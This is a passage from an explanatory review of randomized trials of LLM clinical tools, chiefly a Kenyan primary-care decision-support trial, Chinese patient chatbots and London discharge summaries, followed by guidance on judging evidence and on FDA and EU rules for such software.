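Here cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. When all clusters are the same size, cv is 0 and the formula reduces to the simpler one for clinicians working on prepared cases. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer then implies a correlation of 0.5/89, or about 0.0056. If cv were 0.6, the design effect would rise to about 1.7 and the trial would need roughly 8,700 patients.

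Halving treatment failures is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore. The table compares a halving with a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.6%.

| Step | Fall from 2% to 1% | Fall from 2% to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per arm if all were independent | 2,320 | 17,300 |
| After a design effect of 1.5 | 3,480 | 26,000 |
| After allowing for 10% loss | 3,870 | 28,900 |
| Total for both arms | 7,700 | 58,000 |
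| Officers needed, with 90 patients each | 86 | 640 |

Penda could not have detected the smaller fall by running the trial for longer with the same officers. Hemming and colleagues give a simple check for whether a trial has enough clusters:

clusters per arm > patients per arm if independent × correlation

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6%, the trial would have needed more than 17,300 × 0.0056, or about 97, officers per arm, however many patients each officer saw. It had 51 or 52. With that many officers and unlimited patients per officer, the smallest fall it could have detected with the same probability was from 2% to about 1.5%. For the planned fall to 1%, the minimum was only 13 officers per arm, so the trial had plenty.

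Korom and colleagues found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the tool. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, from 2% to about 1.75%, a trial would need around 150,000 patients to detect the difference. The trial's researchers could not have used the 12.7% figure because they planned the trial before the earlier study had finished.

### Results for patients

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and officer, however, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means a risk about 23% lower with the tool. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

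Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The tool arm had eight more patients with a treatment failure than the control arm, but readers could easily conclude from this figure that it had fewer.

Even if the tool really reduced the odds of failure by 23%, a trial of this size had only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, assuming a design effect of 1.5. The result therefore makes a halving of treatment failures unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a smaller benefit.

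### Results for notes, prescribing and costs

The physician panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits on a five-point scale. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three differences were statistically significant. If half of the treatment plans in the control arm had reached a given rating, about 63% of those in the tool arm would have.

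Part of the improvement may be in how the notes were written, as in Korom and colleagues' study, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the panel did not know which notes came from officers with the tool. However, copied text might have revealed some of them.

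Measures of specific decisions showed little improvement. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for clinic and officer.

| Decision | Control arm | Tool arm | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for a patient with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
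| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in a child under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patient classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

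Officers prescribed antibiotics to 79% of patients with fever in the control arm and 76% in the tool arm. The researchers suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the tool to change, or that the group was too small to show a difference. The group included only 315 patients, so the trial can't rule out a useful improvement in these prescriptions.

Only the diabetes result was statistically significant. The researchers think the tool may have identified some of the "at risk" patients as already having diabetes, which would have removed them from that group. The result could also be due to chance, because they tested many secondary endpoints without adjusting for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

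The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both arms, and patients were equally satisfied. The LLM cost about four cents per patient to run, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the tool arm (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). The University of Birmingham attributes this to more cost-conscious prescribing. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but the researchers had not planned this analysis and present it as exploratory.

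The apparent net saving of 11 cents per patient also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. Penda and its software supplier offer outside groups a demonstration copy for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month for hosting. At that saving, a clinic network paying $500 a month for hosting would need about 4,500 visits a month to cover the bill.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

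Treatment failures were slightly more common in the tool arm, yet the adjusted odds ratio favored the tool. This can happen when the arms are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. The following numbers are invented:

| | Control arm | Tool arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, mostly mild illness | 10 failures in 1,000 patients (1.0%) | 2 failures in 250 patients (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, more serious illness | 10 failures in 250 patients (4.0%) | 32 failures in 1,000 patients (3.2%) |
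| Both clinics | 20 failures in 1,250 patients (1.6%) | 34 failures in 1,250 patients (2.7%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with the tool. The combined failure rate is higher with the tool only because most patients in the tool arm went to the clinic that sees more serious illness. Comparing the arms within each clinic removes this distortion.

The Kenyan arms were just as uneven. At the Kawangware clinic, the analysis included 329 patients in the tool arm and 24 in the control arm. At Pipeline it included 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 and 401. The researchers estimated the tool's effect separately for each clinic. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain.

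Uneven numbers of patients per officer can also distort the comparison between arms. A raw comparison counts every patient equally, so one busy officer with many failures could raise the whole arm's failure rate. The researchers' statistical model accounts for differences between officers and attributes part of such a cluster to the officer instead of the tool. But with 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each, the researchers can't estimate precisely how much officers differed, so the adjusted result depends partly on the model's assumptions.

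The adjusted estimate is still better because it compares patients at the same clinic and the researchers used this kind of model throughout. When they also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis and the officer's experience, the odds ratio fell to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.03). But the result changed direction after adjustment, so it deserves more caution than if the direction had stayed the same.

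The researchers could probably have avoided much of the problem by randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Korom and colleagues did. In the published description of the trial, the researchers mention blocks but no balancing by clinic. Without such balancing, chance can easily put most of a clinic's roughly six officers in the same arm.

### Intention to treat and the excluded patients

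In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever care they received. This preserves the balance created by randomization. If officers with the tool often passed their most difficult patients to colleagues without it, dropping those patients from the analysis would leave the tool arm with easier cases and make its results look better than they should. A per-protocol analysis leaves out participants whose care did not follow the trial's plan.

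Agweyu and colleagues describe their main analysis as intention to treat. They say they kept patients treated by an officer from the other arm and excluded them only from the per-protocol analysis. But according to the trial's flow diagram, they excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both arms, and did so before dividing the patients by arm. They then excluded another 254 who had seen more than one officer.

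The stated reason for excluding the 254 patients is that their exposure to the tool might be unclear. But according to the diagram, each of them saw officers from only one arm, so their exposure should have been clear. The main and per-protocol analyses differed by only 33 patients, all in the control arm.

Excluding a further 570 patients is easier to defend, because their officers had not agreed to take part in the trial.

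The exclusions probably did not change the overall conclusion. One group of 254 excluded patients was split almost evenly between the tool arm (130) and the control arm (124). The other 306 saw several officers and are harder to assess because such patients may be sicker than average. If treatment had failed for 5% of these 560 patients, there would have been 28 more failures, a noticeable addition to the 196 in the analysis. The researchers could settle the question by assigning each patient to the arm of the first officer they saw and repeating the analysis.

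### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

In the tool arm, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control arm. An independent review found that the tool caused none of the serious events. These results are reassuring, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are also compatible with almost twice the odds of death or hospital admission, or about three more such events per 1,000 patients.

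The trial's abstract states that LLM assistance "was safe", but the discussion cautions against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. The discussion's interpretation is better, because a small enough trial would find no significant difference for almost any tool, including a dangerous one.

Researchers can run a non-inferiority trial to show that a tool is not unacceptably worse than usual care. Before the trial begins, they choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The tool passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. This design suits a tool whose main advantage is something other than better outcomes, such as lower cost or shorter visits.

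For example, a health system might accept up to five more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If the true failure rate were 2% in both arms, a trial would need about 12,300 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. With the Kenyan trial's design effect and allowance for losses, the total across both arms would be about 41,000. Ruling out one extra death or hospital admission per 1,000 patients, from a starting rate of four per 1,000, would take around 210,000 patients.

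The Kenyan researchers set no such margin. Their adjusted estimate would have met a margin of five extra failures per 1,000, because its upper limit was one, but the raw difference would not have, because its 95% confidence interval extends to about seven extra failures even without allowing for clustering. Researchers who chose the margin and the analysis after seeing the data could therefore reach either conclusion.

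Contamination and ignored advice are a particular concern in non-inferiority trials. Both make the arms more alike, which makes a benefit harder to detect but also makes it easier for a harmful tool to be judged non-inferior. Researchers therefore usually want the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses to agree.

### Good alerts that officers did not fully follow

The physician panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. It rated 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

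Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response to the advice justified in only 284 cases. Much of the potential benefit may therefore have been lost between the alert and the officer's action, as it was in the earlier *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

The 19.5% figure somewhat overstates how much advice officers rejected. An alert can contain several recommendations, and an officer who adopted the most important one but skipped a minor one would count as partly following the alert. The panel also relied on written records, while the officer had seen the patient and knew what the patient could afford. In the Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients valued the LLM's advice less than physicians who had only read the notes.

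Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time, and that the unhelpful ones were rarely wrong. Her estimate is compatible with the panel's 91.8%, because advice can be safe and appropriate but still tell officers something they already know.

### Why patient outcomes may not have improved

The result was imprecise mainly because the researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They attribute the imprecision to failures being rarer than expected, but the control arm's rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed, and the tool arm's rate was more than twice the 1% they had planned to detect.

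Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the study and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That figure may refer to serious adverse events, for which the published paper gives an estimate of more than 100,000. Trials of that size would be easier to run if researchers could collect outcomes from routine records instead of phoning every patient twice.

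A more convincing explanation is that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, a point Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, made in the University of Birmingham's announcement. A better diagnosis and a clearer note will not change whether a child with a cold is well two weeks later. The officer's decision makes a difference for only a minority of patients, and the tool can help them only if the officer would otherwise have made the wrong decision.

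Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent him home. The fever might have passed within 14 days, and a trial would then have recorded a successful treatment. One case can't show how often the endpoint could miss a benefit like this.

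The researchers add that Penda already had regular audits, peer review and feedback, which may have left less room for improvement than in other clinics. A clinic without these might gain more from the tool, but the tool might also have poorer notes to work from. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

The patients were also young compared with those in many health systems. Only 136 of the 9,347 (1.5%) were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival. A clinic with many patients like the 70-year-old woman on warfarin would probably see more treatment failures, so a trial there could enroll fewer patients, but wrong advice could also seriously harm more of the clinic's patients.

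## Other randomized trials with real patients

Most other randomized trials of LLM tools in live care have measured time, communication or documentation, many with positive results. None of the larger trials used death, hospital admission or diagnostic error as its main endpoint.

### A chatbot that interviews patients before a specialist visit

In China, many patients go straight to a large hospital without first seeing a primary care physician, so the specialist has no referral letter. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot meant to make up for the missing letter. It asks patients about their symptoms and history by voice or text, then writes a report with possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

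The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 individual patients, or relatives who came with them, to three groups at two hospitals in western China. One group used PreA alone, another used it with an assistant's help, and the third didn't use it. The analysis included 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. The trial had three primary endpoints, and the main comparison was PreA alone against no PreA. The intervals in the table were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

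| Primary endpoint | No PreA | PreA alone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes | 1.27 minutes shorter (1.00 to 1.54) |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (five-point scale) | 3.44 | 3.99 | 0.55 points higher (0.46 to 0.64) |
| Specialist's rating of the report's value for coordinating care (five-point scale) | 1.73 | 3.69 | 1.96 points higher (1.86 to 2.06) |

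The time saving is the most reliable of the three results because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the researchers timed only the conversation. Specialists also spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds for the control report. Including reading time reduces the saving from 28.7% to about 24%. Patients also spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, though they may have done so during their wait, which averaged over half an hour.

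The trial's endpoints did not include whether the diagnosis was right or whether the patient recovered, so they can't show whether care in the shorter consultations was as good.

The specialists' ratings differed so much mostly because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any summary would have scored higher. Comparing the chatbot with a short paper questionnaire would have been a fairer test of what it adds. Tao and colleagues describe the difference as a 113% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. If the same scale had run from 0 to 4, the increase would have been 268%.

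Such comparators are a common problem, according to *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the protocol for a review of chatbot trials. Its example is comparing a highly engaging chatbot with minimal education, which can bias the estimated effect.

Patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could have influenced their answers. Their ratings rose by similar amounts on four different questions: 0.55 points for ease of communication, 0.51 for the specialist's attentiveness, 0.59 for personal regard and 0.58 for satisfaction. A generally good impression of the visit could produce this pattern as easily as better communication could. To separate these explanations, researchers could have every patient use the chatbot but send only half of the reports to the specialist, so that patients would not know which arm they were in.

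**Effects on diagnosis and treatment.** Tao and colleagues also tested whether software could tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. The software did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's suggestions. But there is also no sign in the notes that the reports improved diagnosis or treatment, even though 63 of the 111 specialists named the diagnostic suggestions as one of PreA's most valuable features.

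The notes may have been too sparse to show a change. When the researchers compared PreA's reports with the notes for 576 patients, they found that specialists had left roughly a quarter to a third of the relevant entries blank. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases and rarely contradicted them. However, the specialists had read PreA's reports first, which could explain some of the agreement.

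Specialists in the trial saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. Specialists were not randomly assigned to take part, so the participants may already have been faster. The time saved also seems too small to explain the difference, unless each specialist took part for only about one shift. An average of 12 patients per specialist used PreA during the whole trial. At 1.27 minutes per patient, this saved each specialist about 16 minutes in total, enough for three or four more consultations.

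**Use without an assistant.** Consultations were about the same length whether or not an assistant had helped the patient use PreA. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was from about 14 seconds shorter with help to 18 seconds longer. A hospital with similar patients could therefore probably do without the assistant and not have much longer consultations.

Tao and colleagues attribute much of PreA's performance to co-design, in which patients, health workers and administrators helped shape the tool. The trial did not test this, because no group used a chatbot developed in another way. The evidence comes from an earlier experiment with 300 simulated patients, in which a version of PreA further trained on recordings of local consultations did much worse and failed to offer a diagnosis in 30% of cases. Its responses reproduced the habits of hurried clinicians, including their unfriendly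 tone.

### A primary care chatbot that everyone in the trial used

Much the same team developed P&P Care, a chatbot for people with little access to primary care. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, report a randomized trial with 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Participants in both arms used the chatbot. The arms differed only in whether participants first received a set of short lessons, with videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start a conversation with the chatbot.

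The researchers ruled out a usual-care arm because primary care physicians were extremely scarce and reluctant to have their routine work recorded. The trial therefore can't show whether P&P Care is better or worse than seeing a physician or getting no care.

The primary endpoint was awareness of health needs, which blinded raters judged from each participant's conversation with the chatbot. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without them, a difference of 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.71). Conversations were also longer with the lessons (about 1,500 words versus 1,220). Raters have more chances to find signs of awareness in a longer conversation, so the score could rise without the participant understanding more. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's usefulness differed by only 0.12 points.

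The lessons raised awareness by 0.76 points among people aged 40 or over and by 0.38 among younger people. Rural residents gained less than urban residents (0.53 versus 0.73 points), although the researchers had designed the tool especially for places with few resources.

Before the trial, the researchers tested the lessons on simulated patients and found a gain of 1.25 points, twice what they later found in real people. Bean and colleagues had also found in their experiment that simulated patients do better with a chatbot than real patients do.

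Li and colleagues report that none of the chatbot's responses were unsafe or contained invented content. This is hard to reconcile with other studies, such as the Kenyan review, in which 3.4% of outputs contained invented or inaccurate content. P&P Care may have had an easier task, but its evaluators may also have used a looser standard.

### Discharge summaries written from past records

Hospitals use discharge summaries to tell a patient's general practitioner what happened in hospital and what has to happen next. Goldsmith and colleagues compared AI and clinician summaries in a paper published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) is an earlier paper on using LLMs for this task within a secure data environment.

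*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 645 discharge summaries written by GPT-4o mini with 649 written by clinicians. The researchers generated the AI summaries from old records of admissions to five London hospital sites between September 2022 and September 2023. The comparison did not change any patient's care, though news coverage called it a trial. Even if hospital stays were assigned to AI summaries at random, this would have randomized records, not patients.

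Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged summaries by the AI and by clinicians without knowing which were which. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that they would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 18 to 26, if the ratings were independent) easily met the study's non-inferiority margin.

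The AI's summaries were also rated safer. For missing or incorrect information, 26.2% of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For follow-up plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

However, approval did not mean that a summary was safe. If doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries and 26.2% had a harm score of at least 3, at least 18% were approved despite a score that high (92 + 26.2 − 100). Minor changes might have corrected some of these. But the doctors in the study had time to look for mistakes, whereas a tired doctor at the end of a shift might sign a fluent draft without noticing that it leaves out a new drug.

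A live trial could test whether this happens. Doctors would edit and sign the drafts, and researchers would then count missed follow-up tests, medication errors and readmissions. A registry entry on Syfrah describes a pilot for a cluster-randomized trial of this kind, with a tool called CURE. It aimed to test whether help with discharge summaries improved the delivery of care without worsening patient outcomes. The pilot is listed as "withdrawn", which normally means that researchers stopped before enrolling anyone.

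### Scribes, plain-language summaries and patient education

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In a trial by Lukac and colleagues, clinicians documented outpatient visits with one of two scribes or in their usual way. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures related to burnout but had mixed effects on time. Both still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. A benefit is not guaranteed even in documentation, the task these products were built for.

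Burnout scores are hard to interpret because clinicians know whether they have the tool. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial of a generative AI assistant that doctors were already ignoring. If clinicians barely used the assistant, something else may have reduced their burnout, such as the attention they received as study participants.

LLMs can also rewrite medical documents for patients. Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, planned two randomized trials at a neurosurgery department in Dresden, Germany. Patients in the intervention arms would receive medically checked, plain-language versions of key documents before the consultation. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes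 in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received such summaries described better interactions. This result probably comes from one of the Dresden trials. If so, it applies to summaries that someone with medical training has checked, and a hospital that skipped the check might not get the same benefit.

In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis at one Chinese hospital to education from a chatbot called OPBot or to traditional health education. The trial ran from February 2024 to March 2025 and explored feasibility and preliminary effectiveness. Testing whether the chatbot prevents fractures, the main danger of osteoporosis, would require following many more patients for years.

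*A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, a protocol for patients who speak English or Malay, tests counseling by a ChatGPT-based chatbot before colonoscopy. Patients have to empty their bowel by following a diet and taking a laxative, and if they do this badly the physician may miss a growth. The endpoint is the Boston bowel preparation score, which is relevant to the patient's care and quick to measure because the physician assigns it during the procedure. A physician who doesn't know the patient's arm can score the preparation without bias, and a patient's enthusiasm for chatbots doesn't directly affect the score.

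Two details of the protocol could affect the result. Patients in the chatbot arm also receive a personal script with the standard instructions, so the trial can't measure how well they would do with the chatbot alone. The researchers chose a fairly high randomness setting because lower ones produced rigid and sometimes confusing phrasing in a pilot. They found that the higher setting did not make the instructions less accurate, but it makes repeated testing of the doses and times more important.

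### Distance between the endpoint and the patient

The table starts with the endpoints closest to patients' health. It includes the Kenyan trial for comparison. It also includes the London study because of its size, although that study did not take place in live care.

| What the study measured | Study | Participants or records | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* | 9,347 patients of 103 randomized clinical officers | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Too small to detect a modest benefit |
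| Cleanliness of the bowel before a colonoscopy | *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* | Individual patients | Protocol only | Chatbot users also get written instructions |
| Patients' ratings of communication | Tao and colleagues | 2,069 individually randomized patients | 0.55 points higher (0.46 to 0.64) | Patients knew their arm |
| Patients' awareness of health needs | Li and colleagues | 2,113 individually randomized residents | 0.61 points higher (0.51 to 0.71) | Both arms used the chatbot |
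| Length of consultation | Tao and colleagues | 2,069 individually randomized patients | 1.27 minutes shorter (1.00 to 1.54) | No check on whether care was as good |
| Documentation time and burnout | Lukac and colleagues, as summarized by Xi | Clinicians with outpatient visits | Mixed for time, some improvement in burnout | Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe |
| Approval of discharge summaries | Goldsmith and colleagues, as summarized by Yesil | 1,294 past hospital stays | 22.2 percentage points higher (about 18 to 26) | No use in live care |

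### Why positive results cluster in time, communication and documentation

All of the clearly positive results in the table concern time, communication or documents. Sample size explains part of this. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, about 62 patients per arm would have given an 80% chance of detecting the 1.27-minute difference in consultation time, given how much those times varied. The trial had almost 700 per arm, but if 2% of control patients had later needed admission to hospital, it could have reliably detected only a fall to about 0.4% or lower.

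Convenience also affects the choice of endpoints. Software can time a consultation automatically, and patients can fill in a questionnaire before they go home, but follow-up in the Kenyan trial took far more work. A team with a limited budget will tend to choose endpoints that are available the same day. Researchers also choose endpoints they expect their tool to improve.

The most important reason is probably what the tools do. PreA collects information for the specialist and a scribe writes notes, so those are what they affect most directly. An effect on health requires several more steps, and some of the benefit can be lost at each. Suppose a tool improves the information available for 30 patients in 100, the clinician treats ten of them differently as a result, and one of those ten recovers because of the change. The effect on recovery is then one percentage point, compared with 30 for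 information.

All else equal, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many patients. A trial large enough to show that a tool improves notes can therefore be far too small to show that it improves health, even if it does.

Trials that measure both kinds of endpoint in the same patients can help separate these explanations. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, specialists valued the reports and finished sooner, but their recorded diagnoses, tests and treatments did not detectably change. If the notes were complete enough to show a change, the tool probably had little effect on decisions. The Kenyan trial is less informative here because it found better notes but could not rule out a useful reduction in treatment failures.

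PreA, P&P Care and the London tool all appear to have used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models are much better at medical reasoning and might have more effect on decisions. But a better model wouldn't fix a trial design in which the control report is almost empty or the endpoint depends on patients' expectations.

Researchers could also choose events that are more common than death or hospital admission but still matter to patients. For example, they could use hospital records to count patients who return within a month because the same problem is unresolved. If this happened to 15% of control patients, a trial with 690 patients per arm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%.

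## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

A hospital committee considering the antibiotic tool will rarely find a randomized trial of the exact version on sale, with clinicians and patients like the hospital's own. As of December 2026, regulators don't generally require such a trial for this kind of software. The committee therefore has to judge how far the existing studies apply and what it can do about the gaps.

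### Reading the study file

The committee can work through six questions in this order:

1. Is the tested version the one on offer? The vendor should state the model and its release date, the prompt, the settings and the record connections, both for the study and for the product.
2. Do the users and patients match? The Kenyan trial, with clinical officers and mostly young patients, is a poor guide to how hospital physicians would use the tool with 80-year-olds.
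3. Did the researchers set the endpoint in advance? The committee can compare the paper with the trial's registration. If the registration lists hospital admissions as the main endpoint and the paper leads with user satisfaction, it should ask what happened to admissions.
4. Who judged the results? Judges should be independent of the vendor and, where possible, unaware of who had the tool. In the Nigerian study, the tool's users saw a large benefit that on-site physicians could not confirm.
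5. Did anyone look for harms? A report of "no adverse events" is weak evidence unless researchers contacted patients or checked their records afterwards.
6. Who paid, and who analyzed the data? A supplier's involvement, such as OpenAI's in the study by Korom and colleagues, doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes an independent study more valuable.

The hospital can fix some of these weaknesses itself. For example, it can repeat the accuracy test if the vendor has replaced the model. But it can't fix a study in which the researchers chose the endpoint after seeing the results.

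### What researchers should report, and how often they do

Three guidelines list the details a committee should be able to find. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomized trials of AI, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols for such trials, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or test language models. (DECIDE-AI covers early live use.)

*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general guideline for trials. Researchers should state the tool's version, its intended users and the expertise those users need. They should explain where the input data came from, which data they excluded and how they handled poor or missing data. They should also describe the tool's output, how it contributed to decisions, any analysis of errors, and whether others can access the tool.

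SPIRIT-AI covers much the same information, but it is reported before the trial starts, so readers can check whether the researchers kept to their plan. TRIPOD-LLM adds details specific to language models, such as the prompts and how people rated the output.

Compliance with reporting guidelines is poor. Luo and colleagues worked with 41 AI trials from an earlier review in JAMA Network Open, which had found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. In 38 of them, the researchers did not report how they handled poor or missing input data. Most of these trials predate LLM tools, but newer ones are not clearly better. In the review by Chen, Blayne and colleagues, trial reports on LLMs contained on average only 40% of the TRIPOD-LLM items. The 86.5% figure that Luo and colleagues give is the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers about whether a trial had reported each item, not the rate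 of compliance.

A complete report can still describe a bad trial. When details are missing, the committee should ask the vendor for them in writing, because the researchers may have done the work without reporting it.

### The line the FDA draws

In the US, software needs the FDA's attention only if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance on decision support, issued on January 29, 2026, explains which software does not. It has to meet all four of these criteria:

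- It does not analyze medical images, signals such as a heart tracing, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or caregiver.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

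In the FDA's view, software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the criterion on recommendations. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softening of the 2022 guidance, which critics said had held back innovation.

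One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. So the antibiotic tool could probably reach US clinics without FDA review, even though wrong advice could cause serious bleeding in a patient on warfarin.

Whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device can depend on how urgent the situation is. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can be exempt from device rules, but the same program remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that clinicians in urgent situations don't have time to review the basis for the advice and are more likely to over-rely on it.

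The criterion on independent review is based on the assumption that clinicians will judge advice for themselves if they can see the basis for it. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because physicians often gave up a right answer when a cited source seemed to support the tool's wrong one. The criterion is still useful to a committee because the FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing their data and validation results in plain language. A hospital can reasonably ask for that description even if the agency never reviewed the product.

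Other parts of US policy are unsettled. On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the broader category that includes LLMs. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The discussion paper does not change policy, and Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

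Committees should expect few LLM tools to have FDA clearance. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having an LLM function. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, since UpDoc's LLM handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

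### European and UK rules

The EU has no similar exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so an independent certifier has to assess it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. The antibiotic tool would therefore need a certificate in the EU, although it could probably avoid FDA review in the US. The manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence suited to the product's purpose and risks, but not necessarily a randomized trial.

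The EU's AI Act will add requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

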